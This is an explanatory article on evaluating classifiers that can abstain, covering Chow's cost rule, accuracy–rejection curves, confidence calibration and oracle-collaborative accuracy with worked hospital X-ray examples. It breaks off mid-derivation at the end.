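# Measuring classifiers that abstain: accuracy–rejection curves and oracle-collaborative accuracy

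## When should a classifier abstain?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A hospital might use one to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". An ordinary classifier returns one of those two labels for every X-ray, even if the image is blurred or shows a faint shadow that could be either an infection or an old scar. A classifier with a reject option can also abstain, which means it returns no label. The hospital can then show the X-ray to a radiologist or take another picture.

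Most classifiers that abstain produce a confidence score with each label, a number that ranks their predictions from most to least trusted. (Some authors use an uncertainty score instead, which reverses the ranking.) The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier answers if the score reaches it and abstains, or "rejects", otherwise. If the rejected case goes to another decision-maker, the classifier "defers". Coverage is the share of cases the classifier answers, and the rejection rate is the share it rejects, so the two sum to 1. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on answered cases only, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases.

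A high threshold rejects more errors, but it also rejects some correct answers, so the operator needs a principle for setting it.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out the principle in 1957 for machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents, and extended it at IBM in 1970. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprints both papers.

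Suppose that an error costs 1, a rejection costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the classifier's label for a given X-ray is right. Answering then costs 1 − p on average, and abstaining costs c. Answering is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when 1 − p ≤ c, which is to say when

p ≥ 1 − c.

A sensible classifier picks the most probable class, so p is the highest of the class probabilities. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so their units don't. If an error costs £500 and a second reading costs £100, then c = 100/500 = 0.2, and the classifier should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right.

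Take an invented batch of 100 X-rays, with c = 0.2.

| X-rays | Probability that the label is right | Expected errors (and so cost) from answering | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 clear | 0.98 | 1 | 10 |
| 30 fair | 0.90 | 3 | 6 |
| 20 doubtful | 0.60 | 8 | 4 |

Under Chow's rule, the classifier answers the clear and fair X-rays and abstains on the doubtful ones. The total cost is 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, compared with 12 for answering everything. Coverage is 80%, and with 4 expected errors in 80 answers, selective accuracy is 95%. The classifier would have got 12 of the 20 X-rays it abstains on right.

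The selective accuracy (0.95) is higher than the threshold (0.8) because the threshold is only the minimum confidence for an accepted case, and most accepted cases are well above it. Chow proved more generally that the error rate under the optimal rule never exceeds c. The 1970 paper also shows that abstention has diminishing returns. The first rejections remove the cases most likely to be wrong, and later ones remove less error each. Cases at the threshold have an error probability of c, so rejecting a few more of them removes about c errors per rejection.

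If the loss for abstaining, c, is high enough, a classifier should never abstain. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri point out in *Learning with Rejection* that with two classes there is no reason to abstain once c reaches 1/2, because a random guess has an expected loss of 1/2. With n classes the limit is 1 − 1/n, because the most probable class always has a probability of at least 1/n. A classifier that recognizes the ten digits has a limit of 0.9, so it might still abstain at c = 0.85.

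Some errors can be worse than others. Chow noted in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, and missing a pneumonia is presumably worse than a false alarm. The rule then changes slightly. The classifier finds the label with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss exceeds the loss assigned to a rejection.

A more awkward assumption is that every rejection has the same cost c, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Chow's rejects went to "rescan or manual inspection"; Cortes and colleagues mention additional medical tests. If a radiologist reads the X-rays that a classifier rejects and sometimes errs, c has to include those errors. When an error costs 1, a second reading that costs 0.1 in time and is wrong one time in ten gives c = 0.2. If the radiologist struggles with the same X-rays as the classifier, c is higher for the cases the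 classifier tends to reject, and a single value can't be right for every case. Cortes and colleagues let the cost vary from case to case in their general definition, but hold it constant for simplicity in most of their analysis.

### A price, a cap on risk, or a cap on rejections

Often nobody can say how much worse an error is than an abstention, because a missed pneumonia and ten minutes of a radiologist's time can't be measured in the same units. A hospital may find it easier to set a limit. It could cap the selective risk, the share of answers that are wrong, at 5% and have the classifier answer as many cases as possible. Or, if it has few radiologists, it could cap the rejection rate and have the classifier answer the remaining cases as accurately as possible. Explicit penalties remain common in other settings, such as tests that penalise a language model for a wrong answer but not for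 declining.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that these three problems share the same class of optimal rules. The best strategy is always to choose the label with the lowest expected loss, answer if that loss is below a threshold, and abstain if it is above, though the threshold differs between problems. Chow had already proved in 1957 that a rule of this form gives the fewest errors for a given rejection rate. Franc and colleagues extended the result to any loss and to the problem that caps selective risk.

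For the 100 X-rays, a rejection penalty of 0.2, a 5% cap on selective risk and a 20% cap on rejections all lead the classifier to answer 80 cases. It makes 4 errors in those 80, which is exactly 5%.

A rejection rule must handle tied scores. If the hospital allows only 10 rejections, the classifier must answer 10 of the 20 doubtful X-rays, which all have the same score. The optimal rule picks those 10 at random. Expected errors rise to 8 in 90 answers, a selective risk of 8.9%. When scores vary continuously, exact ties almost never occur, so the random step is unnecessary.

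With a fixed penalty for abstaining, the decision about each X-ray depends on that X-ray alone, but with a cap it depends on the whole batch. Under a cap, an X-ray whose label has a 0.85 chance of being right might keep that label on a day of difficult cases but go to the radiologist on a day of easy ones. Franc and colleagues give formulas for the thresholds that the caps imply, but these require the full distribution of cases, which is unknown in practice, so the operator tunes the threshold on past data. Guaranteeing that the cap will hold on new cases requires additional methods. Moving the threshold through all its possible values traces the curve that most evaluations report.

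The proof also shows that the optimal rule needs only a score that ranks cases correctly. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score "proper" if a case with a lower expected loss always gets a lower score, whatever the actual values. With a proper score and a suitable threshold, the operator can reach the same optimal rule as someone who knows every probability exactly. This holds for any fixed classifier. Even if the classifier is mediocre, the rule is the best way to choose which of its answers to keep.

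### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow's proof assumes the true class probabilities are known. A trained model only estimates them, and Chow conceded in 1970 that designers of recognition systems mostly do not know the underlying distributions.

Errors in the estimated probabilities are harmless if they preserve the order of the cases and the operator adjusts the threshold. If they change the order, adjusting a single threshold may not correct them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) illustrates this with two classes that overlap along a single measurement. In the region of overlap, the model overestimates the probability of class 1 and underestimates that of class 2. A single threshold then accepts some class 1 predictions that it should reject and rejects some class 2 predictions that it should accept. Raising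 the threshold fixes the first mistake but worsens the second, and lowering it does the reverse, so no single threshold produces the correct rejection region.

Their remedy is a separate threshold for each predicted class, higher for class 1 and lower for class 2 in the example. Some set of thresholds must do at least as well as a single one, because equal thresholds are a special case. Fumera and colleagues tested the idea on satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell in England, using two classifiers to distinguish sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes and carrots. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single one at rejection rates up to 20%. However, they set the thresholds on the same 5,820 test pixels that they used to measure accuracy. This favours the method with more thresholds to adjust, so the drawn example is a stronger argument for separate thresholds than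 the experiment is.

### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) sorts rejections by the reason the classifier is likely to err.

In ambiguity rejection, the classifier abstains in regions where it cannot recover the relationship between input and label. One cause is overlap between the classes. For example, a patient with pneumonia and a patient without it can have nearly identical X-rays, and training on more X-rays will not separate them. A blood test might, because overlap often means that a relevant measurement is missing. The other cause is a model of the wrong form, such as one with a straight boundary where the true boundary curves. More data will not fix this either, but a more flexible model could.

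Novelty rejection is for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues list four causes of such inputs: situations the training set happened to miss, deliberate attempts to mislead the classifier, broken sensors, and gradual change in the population.

Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. Data uncertainty is noise in the relationship between inputs and labels, which remains even for a perfect model. Model uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and better data or a better model can reduce it. These two categories do not correspond closely to ambiguity and novelty. For example, the straight-line model above produces ambiguity rejections that are due entirely to model uncertainty.

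Chow's rule gives the least protection on inputs unlike the training data. Estimated class probabilities must sum to 1 over the model's classes, so a pneumonia classifier given an X-ray of a foot must still divide the probability between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and may well assign 0.97 to one of them. Less extreme differences from the training data matter more in practice. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, included a cancer-detection task whose test images came from a different hospital system than the training images. Across this and their other tests, confidence became a worse guide to which answers to keep as the test data differed more from the training data.

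### Where confidence scores come from

The simplest score is the highest class probability. Neural networks for classification usually end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers summing to 1. The largest of these numbers is the estimate of p. This score requires no extra computation, and Rabanser and Papernot keep it as their baseline because an earlier large comparison found it hard to beat.

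Other methods measure disagreement among predictions. In an ensemble, the operator trains several networks separately from different random starting points and averages their probabilities, so an X-ray on which they disagree gets a low score. Dropout requires only one network. It switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and if the operator leaves it on at prediction time, repeated passes over the same X-ray give slightly different outputs, whose spread indicates uncertainty. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, combines the predictions of snapshots saved during a single training run, which avoids training a full ensemble.

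The last option is to train a separate selector. Cortes and colleagues learn two functions together, one that predicts and one that decides whether to reject, and they give a case where this is necessary. Suppose inputs lie along a line, and the classifier assigns one label to the left of a cut-off and the other to the right. Its natural confidence is the distance from the cut-off, so it can reject only a band around the cut-off. But the unreliable inputs might all lie at the far left, where the distance is greatest, and rejecting only those requires a separate function. Franc and colleagues take an already trained classifier and fit a second model to predict its loss on each input. They prove that this ranks inputs in the right order, given unlimited data and a flexible enough second model.

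A selector can also work independently of the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues describe filters that screen inputs before they reach the classifier. These filters are suited to detecting novel inputs, which lie far from the training data, but they often reject less well overall because they can't learn from the classifier's mistakes.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if its values match how often predictions are right, so that 80% of predictions scored 0.8 are correct. It ranks well if wrong predictions score lower than right ones.

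Neither property implies the other. In the batch of 100 X-rays, the classifier would get 88 right if it answered them all. A score of 0.88 for every X-ray would therefore be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which ones to pass on. With c = 0.2, the classifier would answer everything under the rule, at a cost of 12 instead of 8. If the original probabilities were instead halved, to 0.49, 0.45 and 0.30, their order would stay the same but they would be badly wrong, and a threshold of 0.8 would reject the entire batch. Someone with past cases to tune on could lower the threshold to 0.4 and recover the optimal rule.

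Whether a classifier's scores need to be calibrated or only rank cases correctly depends on how the operator states the goal. A hospital with a cap on rejections needs only the ranking, since it rejects the lowest-scoring cases until it reaches the cap. A hospital that sets a penalty c for each rejection, and applies the threshold 1 − c directly to the score, also needs calibration.

Calibration is also much easier to repair after training, because standard methods can remap a finished model's scores to fit observed frequencies. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if the remapping strictly preserves order, the classifier answers the same cases as before at any given coverage, so its selective accuracy cannot change. Histogram binning replaces every score within an interval with one value, which can even make the ranking worse by creating ties between cases that had different scores.

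Temperature scaling, the most common of these methods, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. With three or more classes, this can change how some cases rank by confidence, so it could in principle improve selective performance. Rabanser and Papernot tested it on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with three networks of increasing size. It improved calibration in all three but left selective performance almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks, which do reorder the predictions, improved selective performance the most.

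## How is an accuracy–rejection curve built and read?

An accuracy–rejection curve plots selective accuracy against the rejection rate. To draw one, an analyst needs a test set with known labels, the classifier's answer to each case, and a confidence score for each answer. The procedure is:

1. Sort the cases from most to least confident.
2. Compute the accuracy on all of them, which gives the left end of the curve.
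3. Drop the least confident case and recompute the accuracy on the rest.
4. Repeat until one case is left.

Suppose a classifier's answers to ten cases, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong.

| Cases rejected | Answer just dropped | Right answers among the rest | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7 of 10 | 0.70 |
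| 1 | wrong | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| 2 | right | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| 3 | wrong | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| 4 | right | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 5 | right | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| 6 | right | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 7 | wrong | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 8 | right | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 9 | right | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |

Many papers present the same information as a risk–coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. An accuracy of 0.86 at 30% rejection becomes a risk of 0.14 at 70% coverage. Both curves exclude rejected cases from the calculation. Counting those cases as correct, on the assumption that a reviewer will resolve them, gives a different measure.

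### Why the curve can fall

Rejecting the second case lowers accuracy from 0.78 to 0.75, because the classifier had that case right. In general, if m cases remain with accuracy A, dropping a wrong answer raises accuracy by A/(m − 1), and dropping a right one lowers it by (1 − A)/(m − 1). With all ten cases remaining, the gain is 0.078 and the loss is 0.033. The gain grows and the loss shrinks as the classifier's accuracy rises, which helps explain why most published curves climb.

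On a large test set, the curve rises wherever the classifier is less accurate on the next cases to be rejected than on those that remain, and falls wherever it is more accurate on them. Under Chow's rule, the curve can fall only by chance, because the rule rejects the case with the lowest probability of being classified correctly, and the lowest probability in a group can't be above the group's average.

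That argument depends on knowing the true probabilities, so Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, describes the trade-off for the "optimum recognition system". Chow counted errors as a share of all cases. Whatever score is used, that share can't rise as more cases are rejected, because rejecting a case may remove an error but never adds one. Selective accuracy is measured only on the cases kept, so whether it rises depends on how the score ranks them. If a classifier is confidently wrong about X-rays from an unfamiliar scanner, it will keep those answers and reject better ones, which lowers its selective accuracy.

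The curve can even fall over nearly its whole length. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) defines each case's margin as the confidence score if the answer is right and minus the score if it is wrong. If the margins follow a normal distribution, or one of a wider family that includes it, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy when at least half the answers were right to begin with, and steadily worsens it when fewer than half were. Abstaining on low-confidence cases can therefore raise a classifier's overall accuracy while lowering its accuracy on a subset it mostly gets wrong.

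### Comparing classifiers

Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, proposed the curve for choosing between classifiers for gene-expression data. These data record the activity of thousands of genes in each tissue sample, usually for no more than 100 samples. Earlier comparisons required every classifier to label every sample. Researchers generally assumed that the classifier that did best under this requirement would also do best if classifiers could abstain, and Nadeem and colleagues tested that assumption.

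Nadeem and colleagues compared five classifiers. Linear and quadratic discriminant analysis fit a normal distribution to each class and draw a straight or curved boundary between them. Two support vector machines (SVMs) find the boundary with the widest margin, one using a linear kernel, which keeps the boundary straight, and the other a radial kernel, so the boundary can curve. The fifth, a random forest, takes a vote among many decision trees. Most of the experiments used simulated data with 20 informative measurements and 380 useless ones, training sets of 50 to 200 samples, and test sets of 10,000. They computed accuracy at 500 rejection levels, 0.2 percentage points apart, and averaged each curve over 100 repetitions.

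They sorted pairs of curves into three types: crossing curves, which swap places at some rejection rate; diverging curves, which start together and then separate; and evenly spaced curves, which stay roughly the same distance apart. Across 90 experiments, some of which produced more than one type, they counted 43 instances of crossing, 64 of diverging and 22 of even spacing. Contrary to the usual assumption, the ranking of classifiers at zero rejection was often a poor guide to their ranking at higher rates.

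In one simulated setting with 50 training samples, the radial SVM was more accurate than the random forest with no rejection (about 87% versus 85%), but the random forest was more accurate at 50% rejection. In the same setting, the linear SVM and linear discriminant analysis had almost the same accuracy with no rejection. The linear SVM was better between about 3% and 45% rejection, and discriminant analysis was better above that.

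These simulated results come from large test sets, but the results from real patients are less reliable. The colon cancer data cover 62 people, so at 80% rejection only about 12 remain. Nadeem and colleagues averaged 100 curves from repeated cross-validation, which reshuffles the same 62 people and is no substitute for testing on new ones. They give no intervals or formal test for deciding whether two curves cross.

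A crossing matters only if it happens at an acceptable rejection rate. A 50% rate is high, since it sends half the X-rays back to the radiologists, but crossings can happen at lower rates. In *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026), a random forest started with lower accuracy than two boosted-tree models, which build their trees one after another to correct earlier errors, but overtook both at a rejection rate of around 20%.

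To choose among classifiers by their curves, an operator needs either a required accuracy or an allowed rejection rate. Given an allowed rejection rate, the operator finds it on the horizontal axis and chooses the classifier whose curve is highest there. Given a required accuracy, the operator finds it on the vertical axis and chooses the classifier whose curve reaches it at the lowest rejection rate.

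Suppose a second classifier gets only six of the ten cases right but ranks its answers better. Its five most confident answers are right, the sixth is wrong, the seventh is right, and the last three are wrong. Its selective accuracy is 0.60 with no rejections, then 0.67, 0.75, 0.86, 0.83 and 1.00 as it rejects one to five cases. If the operator allows one rejection, the original classifier is better, with an accuracy of 0.78 compared with 0.67. If the operator requires 90% accuracy, the second classifier is better, because it has to reject five cases and the original has to reject seven.

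Sometimes the operator can compare two points on a curve without choosing either limit. In *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) assume that the penalty for a rejection is no greater than the penalty for an error. They point out that if two rejection rules leave the same number of errors, the one that rejects fewer cases is better, whatever the exact penalties. In the ten-case example, rejecting two cases is never the best choice, because rejecting one leaves the same two errors. The sensible places to stop are just after rejecting a wrong answer, at one, three or seven rejections.

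The choice among those three does depend on Chow's cost c. If an error counts as 1, the totals are 2 + c, 1 + 3c and 7c. Rejecting seven cases, the highest point on the curve, has the lowest total only if c is below 0.25. Rejecting three has the lowest total between 0.25 and 0.5, and rejecting one does above 0.5.

The same plot can compare two confidence scores for a single classifier. Their curves start at the same accuracy, because the score has no effect when nothing is rejected, but they too can cross. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) compared an uncertainty score with a score for how robust each prediction was, and found that neither was clearly better across its datasets.

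### Random rejection and perfect ordering

A curve is easier to judge between two reference lines. The lower one shows the expected accuracy if the classifier rejects cases at random. A random subset has the same expected accuracy as the whole set, so the line is flat, at 0.70 in the ten-case example, though the curve from a single random shuffle would vary around it. A score whose curve stays close to this line contains almost no information about which answers are wrong, and one whose curve runs below it is worse than rejecting at random.

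The upper line is the perfect-ordering ceiling, the curve that the same answers would produce if every right one ranked above every wrong one. Let a be the accuracy with no rejections. When coverage is at most a, the classifier accepts only right answers, so its selective accuracy is 1. At higher coverage it has to accept some wrong ones, and its selective accuracy is a divided by coverage. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) describes a classifier with an error rate of 0.29, whose best possible ordering has no errors until coverage passes 0.71.

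For the ten cases, the ceiling is 0.70 with no rejections, 0.78 with one, 0.88 with two, and 1.00 with three or more. The actual curve meets the ceiling at one rejection because the least confident answer was wrong. By six rejections, it is 0.25 below the ceiling because the classifier gave the wrong answer in fourth place higher confidence than four right ones.

The ceiling depends on a, so a more accurate classifier has a higher ceiling. It also assumes advance knowledge of which answers will be wrong, which no score can provide. In the Chow's rule example, the classifier would get 88 of the 100 X-rays right if it answered them all. At 80% coverage the ceiling is 1.00, because all 80 answered X-rays could come from those 88. But the best ranking possible from the images alone keeps the 50 clear and 30 fair ones, with 4 expected errors and an expected accuracy of 0.95. The remaining 0.05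 comes from ambiguity in the images, so a better score can't remove it.

### Why classifiers fall short of the ceiling

Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the ceiling and the actual curve the selective-classification gap, and bound it by a sum of terms, each for a different source of error:

- Noise in the labels. Some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier will be wrong about some of the cases it keeps.
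- Approximation error. The model is too simple, or otherwise unable to match the best classifier, and it mislabels cases that the best classifier would get right.
- Ranking error. The score picks the wrong cases to keep. This term is the average probability of being right in the best set of a given size, minus the same average in the set the classifier actually keeps.
- Sampling error. A finite test set gives a noisy estimate, and the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases.
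- Practical imperfections, mainly training that stops short of the best fit and test data that differ from the training data.

The decomposition is more useful as a checklist of what to fix than as a calculation. Its terms add up to an upper limit on the gap, so they can't be read as shares of it. They also overlap. For instance, a bad ranking lets in more ambiguous cases, which raises the noise term too. The printed formula for approximation error also doesn't quite match its description, because it gives zero for a classifier that labels every X-ray "pneumonia", however many of the patients are healthy.

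The experiments change one source at a time, as far as possible. The table gives Rabanser's figures for the gap, averaged over all coverages, for three image networks on CIFAR-100. A value of 0.086 means that the curve is on average 8.6 percentage points below its ceiling.

| Network | Highest class probability | Same, after temperature scaling | Ensemble of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
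| ResNet-18 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 cut the gap by more than half, a bigger improvement than ensembling gave any of the three networks. Using the much larger WideResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18 made almost no further difference. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the effect of size to lower approximation error. This is plausible, but larger networks also make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer to rank incorrectly. The improvement from ensembling may also reflect fewer mistakes.

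Rabanser and Papernot found a similar effect of model size in Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Going from 4 billion to 12 billion parameters raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and reduced the average gap from 0.107 to 0.082. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. They attribute this difference to label noise, but they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the noisiest quarter probably also contains questions that have a clear answer but are hard for language models.

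### Rescaling the scores

In the small network, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, from 0.142 to 0.008 but barely changed the gap. The curve uses the scores only to sort the cases, so squaring every score in the ten-case example would not change any row of its table.

This is also why the horizontal axis shows the rejection rate. Some papers plot accuracy against the confidence threshold, but *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) warns against comparing models that way. Two models with different temperatures answer different numbers of cases at a threshold of 0.8, so the plot mixes how well they rank cases with how they scale their scores.

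Rabanser and Papernot show that temperature scaling can still reorder cases, using an example with two inputs and three classes. The network's raw outputs are −2, −3 and −3 for the first input, and 0, −0.1 and −3 for the second. The first input has one class clearly ahead of two tied classes, while the second has two classes nearly tied and a third far behind. At a temperature of 1, the confidence scores are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first input ranks higher. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. Such swaps require a particular pattern of outputs, and the table suggests that they are too few to matter much.

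### Common reading errors

Accuracy at the right-hand end of a curve is estimated from very few cases. The last three points of the ten-case curve are all at 1.00, but they are based on three answers, then two, then one. Larger test sets have the same problem at higher rejection rates. With 1,000 test cases and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points with no rejections and about 8 at 95% rejection, where 50 cases remain.

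Many published accuracy–rejection curves have no confidence intervals. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) uses these curves but calls them a "coarse visual way" to assess uncertainty scores and notes that they don't allow rigorous statistical comparisons. For conservative thresholds, Rabanser and Papernot suggest Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution. If a classifier gets three out of three answers right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 0.29 to 1.00.

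The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases, can fail badly here. If the classifier answers only three cases and gets them all right, every resample is also all right, so the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) examines this weakness in small samples with high proportions and proposes adding one or two imaginary successes, and the same number of imaginary failures, before resampling. When two curves come from the same test set, an interval for the difference between them is more informative than separate intervals around each.

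Tied scores cause a less visible error. Suppose the last three of the ten cases, which are wrong, right and wrong, all have the same score. Rejecting two cases gives an accuracy of 0.88 if the file lists the right answer before the two wrong ones, but 0.75 if it lists the right answer last. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) avoids this problem by averaging over all orders of the tied cases. If a tied group of m cases contains e errors and the classifier keeps j of them, the expected number of errors among those j cases is je/m. Here the classifier keeps one of the three, so the expected number of errors from the group is 2/3. Adding the error in fourth place gives 1.67 errors in 8 answers, an accuracy of 0.79.

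At 100% rejection no answers are left, so accuracy is undefined (0 divided by 0). Nadeem and colleagues set it to 1, so that all their curves meet in the top right corner. Rabanser and Papernot set it to 0. Hendrickx and colleagues leave the point out, as does *CUSP* (2026), whose curves stop with one case remaining. A rise to 100% at the end of a curve may therefore come from the convention rather than the classifier's performance. The choice also slightly changes the area under the curve if the test set is small.

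Some classifiers don't give a full curve. Condessa and colleagues note that if a model learns to predict and to reject in a single training run, each new rejection rate may require retraining it, so the analyst may have only a few points to connect.

An operator who picks a rejection rate from the curve may not get that rate in use. The curve rejects a fixed share of a finished test set, but a deployed classifier usually applies a fixed threshold to cases as they arrive. *SelectiveNet* (2019) reports that, for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a threshold set on the training images for 75% coverage gave only 64% on the test images. Setting the threshold on separate data, which needn't have labels, reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. With 1,000 such cases and a target of 80% coverage, the actual coverage will typically miss by a little over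 one percentage point, if new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

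## What does accuracy with an oracle reviewer measure?

A case that a classifier rejects still needs an answer. In the ten-case example, rejecting three X-rays gives a selective accuracy of 0.86, but that figure covers only seven patients. The other three go to a radiologist, and the hospital wants to know how many of all ten will get the right label. The simplest assumption is that the radiologist is always right. The classifier's six correct answers and the radiologist's three then make nine out of ten, or 0.90.

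This score is the oracle-collaborative accuracy, or OC-Acc. The "oracle" is an imagined reviewer who never errs, and the review budget, α, is the largest share of cases the reviewer can take. Evaluators had several reasons to count deferred cases as correct instead of discarding them. The score covers every case, so it can be compared directly with ordinary accuracy, which is its value at a budget of zero. It also reflects that reviewers' time is scarce, because the operator fixes the budget and then measures the resulting accuracy. Finally, it needs no human participants, because the labels in the test set stand in for the reviewer's decisions. A researcher can therefore score any number of models with very little time or money.

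### Origins in exam marking

In 2015, van Dalen, Knill and Gales applied an early version of the idea to a spoken business English exam run by Cambridge English (*Automatically Grading Learners' English Using a Gaussian Process*). Their automatic grader used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here predicted both a grade and a variance, which grew as a candidate's speech became less like the training recordings. When the variance was high, the system could "back off" to human graders.

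They tested the grader on 226 candidates whom expert graders had also marked. They measured correlation with the experts' grades rather than accuracy, because overall grades ran from 0 to 30. The correlation was 0.83 for the automatic grades and 0.85 for the grades given by the exam's original human graders. They then replaced the automatic grades with the experts' grades, starting with those that had the highest variance, and plotted the correlation against the share replaced, which they labelled as a cost. Replacing 10% of the grades raised the correlation to 0.88.

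Replacing all of them gives a correlation of exactly 1, because the experts' grades are also the standard of comparison, which makes the reviewer perfect by construction. A different panel of experts would not have matched these grades exactly, since on another data set the grades from the same group of experts had a correlation of about 0.96 with one another.

Malinin, Ragni and colleagues (2017), in *Incorporating Uncertainty into Deep Learning for Spoken Language Assessment*, applied the same procedure to neural networks that graded the same exam. They drew each grader's curve between reference lines for random and perfect ordering, like those around an accuracy–rejection curve, but the random line rose in a straight line to 1 instead of staying flat.

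### The formula for OC-Acc

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues named the measure in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), which deals with comment moderation. A platform receives far more comments than its moderators can read, so a model decides most of them and sends a fixed share to the moderators.

The model gives each comment a review score, and the comments with the highest scores go to the oracle. The review score is usually an uncertainty score, but it can be any number that ranks the comments. A comment counts as 1 if it is deferred or if the model's own answer is right, and as 0 otherwise. OC-Acc(α) is the average of these values over all comments.

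Kivlichan and colleagues also defined review efficiency, RE(α), as the share of deferred cases that the model would have got wrong. A low value means reviewers mostly confirm answers that were already right.

A simple identity connects the two measures. A case ends up correct in one of two ways:

- The model was right about it, whether or not the case went to the oracle. The share of such cases is the model's ordinary accuracy, Acc.
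- The model was wrong about it and deferred it. The deferred cases are a share α of the total, and a share RE(α) of those are errors, so the share of such cases is α × RE(α).

No case belongs to both groups, so

OC-Acc(α) = Acc + α × RE(α).

Here α has to be the share of cases actually deferred, which can fall below the budget if several cases tie at the cut-off.

In the ten-case example, the three least confident answers are wrong, right and wrong. At α = 0.3, review efficiency is therefore 2/3, and OC-Acc is 0.70 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.90.

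| Cases deferred | Errors among them | Review efficiency | OC-Acc | Expected OC-Acc if deferred at random | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
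| 7 | 3 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |

Counting the same cases another way connects OC-Acc to the accuracy–rejection curve. All the deferred cases count as correct, and so do the right answers among the rest:

OC-Acc(α) = α + (1 − α) × selective accuracy.

For a fixed budget, OC-Acc therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as selective accuracy, but multiplies the differences between them by 1 − α. An evaluator who already has the accuracy–rejection curves learns nothing new from OC-Acc about which classifier is best at a 30% budget. The two measures can disagree, however, about how a single classifier changes from one budget to another, as the table shows when the number of deferred cases goes from three to six.

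The identity also shows why review efficiency is a poor measure of quality on its own. The second classifier from the earlier comparison gets six of the ten cases right, and its three least confident answers are all wrong. Its review efficiency at α = 0.3 is therefore a perfect 1.00, and its OC-Acc is 0.60 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.90, the same as the first classifier's. It ranks its answers better than the first classifier does, but it also makes more mistakes for the reviewer to find.

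Efficiency can also be high when review corrects only a small share of the errors. With one case deferred, the first classifier has an efficiency of 1.00, but two of its three errors remain uncorrected. Kivlichan and colleagues call the share of all errors that reach the oracle "review effectiveness", which is 1/3 here.

The error rate after review, 1 − OC-Acc(α), is the share of all cases that the model got wrong and did not defer. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call this quantity the generalized risk in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Chow plotted the same error rate in 1970, about fifty years before OC-Acc was named.

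### Why OC-Acc always rises

Selective accuracy can fall as a classifier rejects more cases, but OC-Acc cannot, because it equals 1 minus Chow's error rate, which never rises. If the budget grows from α₁ to α₂, the cases already deferred stay deferred and each newly deferred error becomes a correct answer, so

OC-Acc(α₂) − OC-Acc(α₁) = (errors among the newly deferred cases) / n ≥ 0,

where n is the total number of cases.

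The proof makes no assumption about the review score, so it holds even for a useless one. If the classifier defers cases at random, the expected share of errors among them is the same as among all cases, 1 − Acc. Putting that into the identity as the review efficiency gives

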